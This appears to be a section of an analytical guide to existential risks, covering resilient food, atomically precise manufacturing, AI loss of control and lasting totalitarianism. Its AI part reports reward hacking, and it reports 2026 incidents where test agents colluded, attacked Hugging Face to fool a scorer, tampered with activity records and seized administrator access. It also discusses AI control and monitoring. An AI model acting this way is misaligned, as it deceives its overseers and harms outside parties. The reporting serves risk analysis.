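Plans for feeding people after a war would help even if diplomacy failed, or after a huge volcanic eruption. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance each year of a nuclear winter that kills 2 billion people, which is an expected 2 million deaths a year. If spending $20 million a year on resilient food would prevent 1 per cent of them, it would save 20,000 lives a year in expectation, at $1,000 each, which compares well with bednets. If the chance of such a winter is only 0.01 per cent a year, the cost is $10,000 per life and bednets are better. Jehn thinks the hardest problems would be trade and cooperation, so a donor may do more good by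 helping governments plan for continued food exports than by funding more research on seaweed.

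## Why was nanotechnology on the list, and why is it seldom funded now?

Nobody has built the kind of nanotechnology that Bostrom's list was concerned with. Today the term "nanotechnology" mostly refers to work on matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres across (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre), such as carbon nanotubes and ultra-thin coatings. Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, wrote in a short review, *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), that it knew of no argument that such materials could cause a global catastrophe.

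The hazard is atomically precise manufacturing, also called molecular manufacturing. The engineer K. Eric Drexler, who proposed it, describes a "nanofactory" that could fit on a desk. It would take in simple molecules made of common elements such as carbon and nitrogen. Tiny motors and conveyors would press the molecules together in a programmed order, so that each bonded where the design required. Larger devices would join these small parts into bigger ones until the factory had made a computer, a solar panel or another nanofactory.

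Drexler calculated in 1992 that such a system could assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (a little less than three hours). A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If each device added a million atoms a second, the factory would need about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices to finish in that time. Nobody could make that many one at a time, so the idea depends on devices that can build more devices.

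### Runaway replication

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler imagined "assemblers" that could build many things, including copies of themselves. He warned that tough artificial "bacteria" might outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days" (reprinted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*). People came to call this scenario grey goo.

Repeated doubling explains the short timescale. Suppose a replicator weighs 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, about as much as a bacterium, and copies itself every 10,000 seconds. The dry weight of all living things is very roughly 10¹⁵ kilograms, or 10³⁰ times as much. A hundred doublings multiply a quantity by about 10³⁰, so the replicators would reach that weight in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Some bacteria can double even faster, every 20 minutes, but they never reach that weight because they run out of food and other organisms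 eat them. The danger therefore depends on whether someone could build a replicator that escapes these limits.

In 2002 Bostrom worried mainly that someone would release self-replicating nanomachines on purpose. He thought a destructive replicator would be easier to build than a defence against it, so for a time safety would depend on keeping the technology out of the wrong hands. Keeping it out of the wrong hands could be harder than controlling nuclear weapons, as it could be for engineered germs. He was less concerned about accidents. Engineers could make the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature, or design them so that almost any mutation would stop them working, though he added that armies might not accept such limits.

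Two years later Drexler and Chris Phoenix, a researcher on molecular manufacturing, argued that useful manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, called systems without them simpler and more efficient. A nanofactory could still make the parts of another nanofactory, but it would need prepared chemicals, power and instructions from outside. A replicator that lived in the wild would have to find and digest its own raw materials and carry everything required to copy itself, and a manufacturer would have no reason to add those abilities.

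This is a good argument against grey goo as an industrial accident, but it does not rule out a deliberate attack. According to Open Philanthropy, both men thought runaway replicators were possible in principle, and Phoenix thought someone would probably try to make them one day. They also thought other dangers from the technology were more likely and would come sooner.

In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) blamed the grey goo scare on a misreading of his original book, which had explained that sensibly designed assemblers would be harmless. This is only partly fair, because the book had also warned that certain accidents with replicating assemblers must never happen.

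### Cheap weapons

The other threat is that someone could use a nanofactory to make weapons from common materials. This would not require machines that can survive in the wild, and the factory's owner could test a new design soon after finishing it. Open Philanthropy guessed that the most worrying products would include new kinds of drones and uranium-enrichment centrifuges that were much easier to make. Small groups might then get weapons that only states can make today, so the technology could increase the danger from other hazards on the list.

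Bostrom described two ways molecular manufacturing could upset relations between states. It could create arms race instability, where each side has a strong incentive to keep adding weapons, and crisis instability, where each side has a strong incentive to strike first. He cited an argument that it would make both worse than nuclear weapons did.

Drexler calculated that a production system could double its own capacity in under 10,000 seconds, or between eight and nine times a day. A one-kilogram factory could therefore become about 400 kilograms of factories after one day and 160 tonnes after two. If two rivals started with factories of the same size, the one that started a day earlier would have about 400 times the other's capacity. A government that saw its rival begin might feel it had only hours to act. In practice, growth would slow when the factories ran short of raw materials or energy,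 but even a brief lead might be decisive.

Such a war, like a nuclear war, would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* suggests that the technology might also reduce existential risk, by improving medicine enough to help people withstand a pandemic or by giving states weapons that are more useful to them and less dangerous to humanity. 80,000 Hours is unsure whether developing the technology would be good or bad overall, so it is hard for a donor to know whether to speed up the research or slow it down.

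### Could anyone build it?

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, a family of carbon molecules. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of letters between the two men. Smalley had pictured an assembler that held individual atoms with tiny fingers. He argued that the fingers, made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to fit around a chemical reaction and too sticky to release the atoms they held.

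Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold whole molecules and bring their reactive parts together. The other atoms would stay in place because they were already bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes don't need fingers either, nor do ribosomes, which make proteins in living cells.

Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, and that nothing working in water could make steel or a silicon crystal. A machine that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that nobody had demonstrated. Drexler said that conveyors would bring molecules together, and that keeping other molecules away would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley thought that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that very few reactions would work reliably.

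Smalley's objection about fingers fails against the machines Drexler described. His objection about reactions is much stronger, because a nanofactory needs many reliable reactions and Drexler could point only to calculations and partial parallels. But Smalley treated the lack of a working strategy as a sign that the idea was impossible, which doesn't follow. He was also wrong that enzymes need water, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that some work in organic solvents.

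The US National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), written by a committee of scientists at the request of Congress, explains that errors are a central difficulty. When molecules assemble themselves, nothing corrects the errors, so the chance of a fatal one grows with the number of parts. At one error per million parts, a product with a billion parts would contain about 1,000 errors. Factories avoid this by sorting components and discarding bad ones, and cells have their own ways of correcting errors.

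To make large objects, a nanofactory would need very few errors, very high speed and almost perfect energy efficiency. The committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how well such systems would do on any of these measures. Modelling can show that a structure would be stable once built, but not how to build it with tools that do not exist yet. The committee recommended funding experiments to test the theory.

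Drexler welcomed the report as the first competent judgement in 20 years. It took the idea more seriously than Britain's Royal Society, which had seen no evidence for such machines in the scientific literature. Open Philanthropy notes that the committee found no specific technical flaw in the calculations. But the committee called the technology unpredictable and did not endorse it, so its report is consistent with both Drexler's hopes and Smalley's doubts.

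### The research today

Researchers follow two routes that might lead to a nanofactory. The "hard" route uses scanning probe microscopes, whose needles can end in a single atom. IBM researchers used one to spell the company's name in individual atoms, and by 2004 an Australian project had put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in a silicon crystal. These experiments show that people can position atoms, but only very slowly. At one atom a second, assembling a kilogram of carbon would take about 100 million times the age of the universe.

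The "soft" route uses biological molecules, which assemble themselves in huge numbers at once. In DNA origami, researchers choose DNA sequences so that the strands fold into a planned shape. In 2025 a group led by Oleg Gang at Columbia University published a method for working out which DNA blocks would assemble into a chosen three-dimensional pattern. Protein design, for which David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, has advanced even faster, largely because of AI. In 2025 Baker and colleagues reported new computer-designed enzymes that could carry out a reaction with several steps.

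Drexler hopes to use soft machines like these to build stiffer ones, then use those to build nanofactories. The physicist Richard Jones also favours starting with soft machines, but sees no clear way to get from them to stiff ones, though he cannot rule it out. The new proteins and DNA structures have uses in medicine and materials, so work on them will continue even without interest in nanofactories. As of 2026, nobody has made a general-purpose machine that builds large objects molecule by molecule, let alone one that can build another such machine. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) describes a field in its early stages, without a unified discipline, whose literature is often dominated by older speculative papers.

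### Why donors mostly look elsewhere

In the 2008 poll at Oxford, nanotechnology weapons tied with AI as the most likely cause of extinction. Ord's 2020 table gave nanotechnology no separate figure. The loss of interest in nanotechnology doesn't mean that anyone has shown it to be harmless, and a technology that is unlikely to arrive can still be a large risk. If nanotechnology had a 4 per cent chance of arriving by 2040, and a 5 per cent chance (a figure invented for this example) of causing an existential catastrophe if it did, the risk would be 0.2 per cent, twice Ord's estimate for nuclear war.

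The field is also extremely neglected. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, had an income of $814,135 in 2013, and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing had $2,194. The US government's nanotechnology programme had a budget of more than $1.5 billion for 2015 but made no focused effort to build a nanofactory. Drexler says the programme's organisers treated the subject as taboo, while Jones thinks progress was slow mainly because the science is hard.

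Tractability is the weak point. Open Philanthropy considered several things a donor could pay for and recommended none of them:

- Meetings and studies might produce agreement on whether the technology is feasible, but similar efforts had run into difficulty before.
- Research on arms control or economic effects might be premature without that agreement.
- About $150 million over ten years would significantly expand the science, by Jones's estimate, but it might also bring the danger closer.
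- Monitoring is cheap, but it reduces the risk only if someone can act on a warning.

Drexler suggested building nanofactories that could make only a limited range of products, none of them weapons. He knew of no research agenda for nanotechnology safety like those that already existed for AI. Safeguards are hard to design when nobody knows how the nanofactories will work.

Open Philanthropy based its review largely on conversations with five people, including Drexler and Phoenix. The review's author had once worked with Drexler. Even Drexler and Phoenix, who expected the fastest progress, said only that a dangerous form of the technology might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The decade has passed without that investment, so the technology's absence doesn't show that they were wrong. The other three expected it later. All five thought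 its development was very unlikely to surprise a close observer, unless perhaps a government worked in secret.

80,000 Hours lists the problem as "sometimes recommended". It thinks donors and researchers have more concrete ways to prevent pandemics, and that nuclear weapons and AI are more likely to cause an existential catastrophe. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing problem profile*, an earlier version, used the label "potentially top depending on fit", though only the wording may have changed.

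In 2022, Ben Snodin, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, argued for a small effort on nanotechnology strategy. He put the chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible at between 20 and 70 per cent, and estimated that the equivalent of about one full-time person was working on strategy for it. He wanted two or three people to be spending at least half their time on this work within three years. They could list the warning signs to watch for, or work out what they would do if they knew the technology would arrive in 2032. Such work may take years, so waiting for those signs before starting could leave too little time. But Snodin opposed speeding up the technology, because its effects could be very good or very bad and faster progress might be hard to reverse. For someone equally suited to work on nanotechnology, AI and biological risks, he ranked nanotechnology slightly below the other two.

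Funding a few researchers is sensible, because their salaries cost little and the first careful study of a neglected subject may find something useful. The same argument does not support a large programme, since nobody has yet described enough work for a hundred researchers.

### What would move it back up

The most direct evidence would be a machine that follows a program to join many kinds of molecules, with few errors and no one guiding each step. If it worked outside water, that would also answer much of Smalley's objection. A machine that could build a more precise successor would be stronger evidence, because each generation could help make the next. It would also be a sign if companies formed to build such machines, or if leading researchers suddenly stopped publishing, which might mean a government had hired them for secret work.

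Faster research by AI could change the ranking before any of this happens. Snodin's estimate of a 4 to 5 per cent chance of arrival by 2040 had two parts. One was a 1 to 2 per cent chance that nanotechnology would arrive before AI had transformed the world. The other multiplied the chance of such AI by 2040, the chance that nanotechnology is possible, and the chance that it would then follow by 2040:

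**0.16 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.032, or about 3 per cent**

If the chance of transformative AI by 2040 is 50 per cent instead of 16, the part of the probability that depends on AI rises to 10 per cent. Snodin called these guesses unstable, but that part already made up most of the total. If nanotechnology does arrive through AI, the years of visible progress that would normally give warning might shrink to months, which is a reason to prepare earlier. It is also a reason to work on AI instead, because plans made today may be of little use once AI has changed who does the research and who controls it.

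## Why is artificial intelligence now ranked first?

80,000 Hours has considered losing control of AI systems the world's most pressing problem since 2016, according to its *'Warning shots' for AI*. AI makes up more than half of Ord's estimate of total existential risk. In 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that called preventing extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*).

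AI could also help people make dangerous germs or seize power, but those who rank it first mostly fear that AI systems will escape human control. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that in September 2026 a United Nations scientific panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Such a situation could be brief and local, so those who consider it an existential risk have to explain why it might become permanent and worldwide.

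### The argument

The argument has five premises:

1. AI systems will become better than people at most of the work that gives people power, such as science, strategy and persuasion.
2. Some of these systems will pursue goals that their makers did not intend.
3. Those systems will try to gain and keep power, because power is useful for almost any goal.
4. People will be unable to take that power back.
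5. Losing it for good will destroy most of humanity's potential.

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) applies a more detailed version of this argument to the period before 2070. He contrasts AI with a nuclear accident because a capable system with the wrong goal might resist the people trying to correct it, whereas contamination, though hard to clean up, does not resist.

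Four of Carlsmith's probabilities give the 13.5 per cent chance of damaging power-seeking mentioned earlier. He then gave a 40 per cent chance that this would grow into the disempowerment of nearly everyone, and a 95 per cent chance that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe:

**0.135 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5 per cent**

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. Because the probabilities multiply, a critic needs to reject only one premise, but must consider it very unlikely. Someone who thinks that one of his original probabilities is ten times too high still gets a risk of about 0.5 per cent, five times Ord's estimate for nuclear war.

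### Will AI outperform people?

Much of the recent evidence concerns AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, described a test built from freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. By then, AI systems completed about 40 per cent of the jobs acceptably, up from fewer than 2 per cent a year earlier, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). Christiano also claimed that AI's advances in mathematics in October surpassed those of the previous decade.

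Freelance jobs come with instructions and a client who can judge the result, and mathematicians can check a proof. AI may progress more slowly at work where nobody can quickly tell good results from bad.

AI research matters most here because, if AI systems took it over, each improvement in AI could speed up the next. Christiano put the chance of sustained acceleration at about two thirds, up from one half two months earlier, and said he had low confidence in the data. He said that three researchers from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, spent weeks examining private data at Anthropic and reached a similar conclusion but could not publish their results. *At a glance*, an index of essays by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, includes one from August 2026 that reports early evidence from two case studies that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research.

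Both could be right, because agents may do most of the programming while people still choose the questions and interpret the answers. If AI did 90 per cent of the work almost instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go about ten times as fast. If AI could do only half of the work, research would go at most twice as fast, however quick the AI was. Forecasts of sudden acceleration therefore depend on how much of the work people would still have to do.

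Narayanan and Kapoor set out the best-known opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They accept that AI's abilities may keep growing, but expect its effects on society to take decades. Factories gained little from electricity until nearly 40 years after the first central power station, because their owners first had to redesign them. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will ever be much more capable than people who use AI, and predict that it will not meaningfully beat trained human teams at forecasting political events.

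Slow adoption of AI by hospitals and law firms gives society time to adjust, but it offers less protection if the danger starts inside an AI company, which can use a new model before anyone else does. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and had underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking.

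Other sceptics doubt the current method of building AI. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, because text contains too little information about how the physical world behaves. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that these models fail unpredictably on problems unlike those in their training data. If either is right, the danger may come later and from a different kind of system, which would leave more time to prepare. Neither argument rules out machines that outperform people, and LeCun himself wants to build systems that learn how the world works.

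BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano sees no evidence that AI development will slow within four years. Forecasts of slower progress deserve some weight, since new technologies often disappoint. But the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who were among the least worried about AI, have so far underestimated its progress.

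### Will its goals be the intended ones?

Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding some behaviour, not by writing in a goal line by line, and a system may learn something that earned the reward but isn't what they wanted. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* describes a simulated gardener that lost points for every dry tomato plant it could see, and put a bucket over its head so that it could not see them. Another system learned to open chests with keys. When researchers moved it to a place with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Making systems pursue the goals their developers intend is called alignment.

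Thorstad, who wrote the paper, accepts that small errors of this kind are likely but denies that they will grow into disastrous ones. Unlike the gardener, who had no idea what gardening was for, language models have been trained on a great deal of writing about human values. When Thorstad asked one whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

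A system's ability to explain a rule does not show that it will follow the rule, though it is a good reply to the old fear that a machine would take an order too literally. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that present training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly.

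Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to catch such faults early, because a system has to work well on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones. For example, no one would give a more important job to a robot that stole paperclips because it was told to fetch them quickly. This works if a system behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) therefore treats a system's awareness of whether it is in training or in use as one of the preconditions for the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to check it.

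### Will it seek power?

A system cannot finish a task if someone switches it off, and it can do most tasks better with more money, computers and access. The idea that very different goals give reasons to seek the same things is called instrumental convergence. Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove a version of it mathematically. If a system could bring about ten outcomes, only one of which involved being switched off, and its goal ranked them at random, there would be a nine-in-ten chance that the best one required it to stay on.

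Developers do not choose goals at random, though, and staying switched on is far less extreme than taking over the world. Thorstad's main objection is that an agent can find power useful without pursuing it by any means. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. For the argument to work, AI systems must care so little about such things that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity. He finds that neither the informal arguments nor Turner's theorem establishes this.

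LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a different objection in 2019, arguing that the drive to dominate evolved in social animals and does not come with intelligence. Carlsmith can accept this, because his argument needs only a system that makes plans and recognises that power would help them succeed. Thorstad's objection is harder to answer. It leaves open how firmly a trained system will keep to its other values when breaking a rule would help it succeed, which experiments can at least begin to test.

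### What did the incidents of 2026 show?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into computer systems. About a third of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and training had taught the agents to keep trying. According to 80,000 Hours, around 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated began exchanging messages and looking for ways to cheat. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find information that would help them fool the scoring system. Some agents also tampered with records of their activity. Later, agents in a separate test gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's computing system. OpenAI noticed on 19 July, at least eleven days after the agents first made contact.

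Other organisations then looked for similar behaviour. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases (about 1 in 47,000) in which its models had intruded on real companies. The UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 1 in 12) of a hacking test. The tests differed too much for either rate to show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

These incidents are evidence that AI systems can pursue a goal their makers did not intend, in this case a high score by any means. The agents also acquired access and hid what they did because it helped with that goal, as instrumental convergence predicts. They knew enough about the rules to expect that someone might catch them cheating, which gives us less reason to hope that a model will comply just because it understands what people want.

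But the tests called for hacking, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards. Nobody has shown that the agents had any aim beyond the tests. Christiano thinks the episode went almost as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome or try to gain complete control. Hugging Face locked out the last of them within days, and the attack did no major damage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) puts three of the summer's incidents at Level 2 on its scale for loss of control.

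Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. That is a fair criticism of people who describe the agents as conscious rebels, but an agent can do damage in pursuit of a score without feelings or a will of its own.

Kapoor and Narayanan see the incidents mainly as security failures, and agree with security experts that OpenAI took inadequate precautions. They also think the incidents support their view that danger will grow gradually, since the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm. This argument has some merit, but it can only take account of incidents that people have found. In September, independent researchers published evidence that OpenAI agents had used a German website without authorisation in May and June, months before the public knew.

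### Could people take control back?

Christiano, quoted in Wells's *Driverless* (2026), defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots". Anyone who tried to stop them, even an American president, would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the United States military. He thinks such systems might have advantages in hacking, persuasion, robotics and weapons design.

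If this happened, people would have much less hope of recovery than the survivors of a nuclear war. Soot falls out of the sky after some years, and nothing prevents the survivors from rebuilding. A capable AI system acting to keep its power could watch for and block every attempt to take that power back. This is one of the best reasons for ranking AI above hazards that might kill as many people.

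According to Infobae, Christiano estimated in September that the chance of a catastrophic loss of control was 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three. A steady risk of 4 per cent a year would give only 11.5 per cent over three years, so he evidently expects the danger to rise. In November he said that if companies developed AI as fast as they could, the odds of a takeover would be roughly even. He expects them to go more slowly and the risk to be much lower, though still exceptionally high. He has no mathematical model behind these figures and says any number is subjective opinion.

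Experts disagree widely about how likely people are to lose control of AI. The first *International AI Safety Report*, which a panel chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025, found that some considered this implausible, some considered it likely, and others gave it a modest likelihood but thought it deserved attention because it would be so severe.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who are among the doubters, favor AI control, which means limiting what a system can do, whatever its goals. A company can give an agent access only to the files it needs, have simpler programs watch it, and make its actions reversible. People can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses before a hostile system exploits them. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that control without alignment is enough. Control has a good chance of working against systems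 about as capable as the people and programs watching them, but it is less convincing against billions of systems that think much faster than people, which Christiano considers possible within four years.

The two also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it with an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further observations settled that question by ruling out an impact, so the comparison supports funding research into misalignment.

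Philip Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, arguing that the AI industry itself has imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. Companies may gain from making their products sound powerful, and safety organisations raise money from worried donors. But a motive to exaggerate does not show that a claim is false, and some of the most prominent warnings come from academics such as Stuart Russell.

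### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI system tried to seize it. Economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages on what they want. About 60 per cent of American national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives them a reason to listen to the public.

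If AI does nearly all the work more cheaply, those reasons weaken. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that does not. A government that collects most of its taxes from AI companies depends less on its citizens, and those companies can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Each change makes the next harder to resist, even if no one intended the result.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two forms of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but direct a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose people direct 95 per cent of an economy and AI systems direct 5 per cent. If the human part grows by 2 per cent a year and the AI part by 20 per cent, after 30 years people would have about 80 per cent more but would direct only about an eighth of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until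 many people can no longer afford necessities.

People might survive either outcome, or a sudden takeover, and still lose most of humanity's potential. Even if machines running the world for their own purposes kept people comfortable, those people and their descendants would have no way to choose a better future. In Bostrom's scheme, such a world is a flawed realization. In Greaves's terms, the expected value of the future has fallen by a large fraction, with almost no chance of recovery.

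Relative disempowerment is not always an existential catastrophe. If AI systems governed well and people could still change course, humanity might have lost very little. Thorstad notes that some philosophers would also accept a future without humans if our successors were wiser and more numerous than we are. Carlsmith sets aside cases in which people choose to hand over power, because he is concerned with systems that take it from them.

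*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. The assumption is doubtful, because mass unemployment could cause political conflict that stops investment in AI. A gradual loss would also give voters years to tax AI companies or share out ownership. Narayanan and Kapoor take inequality and the erosion of democracy very seriously but think they are unlikely to be existential risks. The argument for gradual disempowerment has the advantage of not depending on the disputed claim about power-seeking, but it is weaker in requiring so many people to fail to act for so long.

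### How much is being done, and does it help?

Stephen McAleese, who surveyed the field in 2025, estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on policy and other non-technical safety work. Donors gave very roughly $100 million a year to AI safety in the mid-2020s, about ten times the figure for 2017. Stanford University's AI Index put corporate investment in AI at about $250 billion in 2024, roughly 2,500 times what donors gave to safety. The comparison is crude because it leaves out safety teams inside the companies and counts investment that has little to do with making AI more capable. But even if safety spending were ten times higher, corporate investment would still be about 250 times as large.

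However, AI risk is less neglected than it was in 2017. If returns are logarithmic and the danger is unchanged, a dollar given now does about a tenth as much good as one given then. A higher estimate of the danger can offset this, so the case for new donations now depends more on the probability of catastrophe and on whether the work succeeds.

Technical work has produced useful methods but no solution. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. This method made chatbots far more helpful and less offensive, but users still find ways around their refusals. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Kapoor and Narayanan believe that known control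 methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. If they are right, part of the problem is technically easy to solve, but it is hard to get companies to use the methods they already have.

Policy work made more visible progress in 2026, mostly after July. In an open letter, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the means to slow automated AI development. OpenAI temporarily put its largest planned training run on hold. More than 100 companies signed a nonbinding call for joint defence against AI hacking, and two members of Congress announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. These responses show that public attention can change what companies do, at least briefly. They give little evidence yet about whether governments can keep companies to a slower pace when a rival might overtake them.

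Safety work can also speed up the technology it is meant to control. Training with human feedback made AI systems easier to direct, but it also made ChatGPT possible, which set off a commercial race. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, hoping to influence its approach to safety. People who left OpenAI partly over safety then founded Anthropic, which is now one of OpenAI's main rivals. If a new method made each AI system a fifth less likely to escape control, but was so useful that companies deployed twice as many systems, the expected number of escapes would rise by 60 per cent. Defenders reply that companies would have found such methods anyway, and that safety researchers learn more by working with the most advanced models. No one can know what would have happened without this work, so donors should be warier of research that makes models more useful than of research that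 mainly reveals their faults.

Some policies seem sensible only on one view of the danger. Restricting powerful models to a few companies might contain a dangerous system, but Narayanan and Kapoor warn that it would concentrate power and leave society less resilient. Requiring companies to disclose incidents and admit outside investigators makes sense on either view. After the July attack, three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had six days of supervised access to OpenAI. Theirs is the only independent investigation that 80,000 Hours lists. Donors could pay for many more investigators, but the investigators would get access only if the companies agreed or the law required it.

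## Could a totalitarian state last for ever?

A small group of people might also take control of the world and keep it. Their regime might kill nobody, but it would still be an existential catastrophe if it ruled everywhere, made the future far worse than it could have been, and left nobody able to remove it. All three conditions are necessary. A dictatorship in one country would leave the rest of humanity free, and a world government that ruled well, or that voters could dismiss, would leave most of humanity's potential intact.

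A world tyranny that collapsed after a thousand years would be dreadful for everyone who lived under it, but humanity could still recover. Whether totalitarianism is an existential risk therefore depends largely on how long such a regime could last.

### How past regimes ended

Bryan Caplan, who wrote the chapter on totalitarianism in Bostrom and Ćirković's edited volume, says that totalitarian rulers want to change what people are like, whereas an ordinary dictator mostly wants them to obey. Totalitarian rulers use an official ideology, a single party, secret police and control of the economy to do this. He puts civilian deaths at about 65 million under Mao, 25 million under the Nazis and 20 million under the Soviets.

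None of these regimes stayed totalitarian for long, and Caplan asks whether that was inevitable or lucky. The Nazis fell because they lost a war. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy, so Caplan thinks a more cautious Hitler could have ruled for life. Stalin and Mao did rule until they died, but Khrushchev then released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese farmers return to something close to private farming. In 1985 the Soviet leadership chose Mikhail Gorbachev, whose modest reforms got out of control, and the Soviet Union dissolved six years later.

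Caplan argues that these systems changed because new leaders had lost faith in them, not because they had stopped working. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. The new leaders had lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can keep its future leaders from learning of a better way to live by isolating itself, as North Korea has done, but it then falls behind its rivals in technology and military power.

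This explanation fits the available evidence, but there is little of it. Caplan himself counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one observation. He also thinks the Soviet leadership could have survived by considering only hard-liners for the top post, although an ambitious sceptic could have posed as a hard-liner.

### What would remove those weaknesses?

A totalitarian world government would face no foreign armies and have no freer neighbours. It could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind other countries. Caplan thinks a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would be nearly as stable. He expects any world government to begin democratically, perhaps growing out of regional unions like the European Union. Bostrom suggested to him that a democratic world government might protect people from tyranny better than today's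 system does. Caplan replied that if such a government turned totalitarian, no free country would be left.

Caplan thinks better surveillance would help such a regime less than people expect. After Stalin's death, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the Soviet public afraid. The main danger to the regime came from secret doubters inside the party. Brain scans might expose such doubters, and genetic selection might stop them from being born. Drugs could make a whole population docile, so the regime would need little violence. Life extension would solve the problem of succession, and Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if they had never aged.

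He estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand, and showed how the figure would change under different conditions.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
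| The number of countries does not fall in a thousand years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

These numbers don't fit Caplan's claim elsewhere in the chapter that a world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. If "likely" means at least 50 per cent, and a world government means a single country, the risk from that route alone is at least 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 per cent, more than twice his total. For the total to be 5 per cent, the chance that the world becomes one country can be at most about 20 per cent.

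Spread evenly over ten centuries, Caplan's 5 per cent is about 0.5 per cent per century. That is five times Ord's estimate for nuclear war and a twentieth of his estimate for AI. But Caplan's figure includes regimes that would fall after a thousand years, so his estimate for a permanent one should be lower.

### What the record of dictatorships shows

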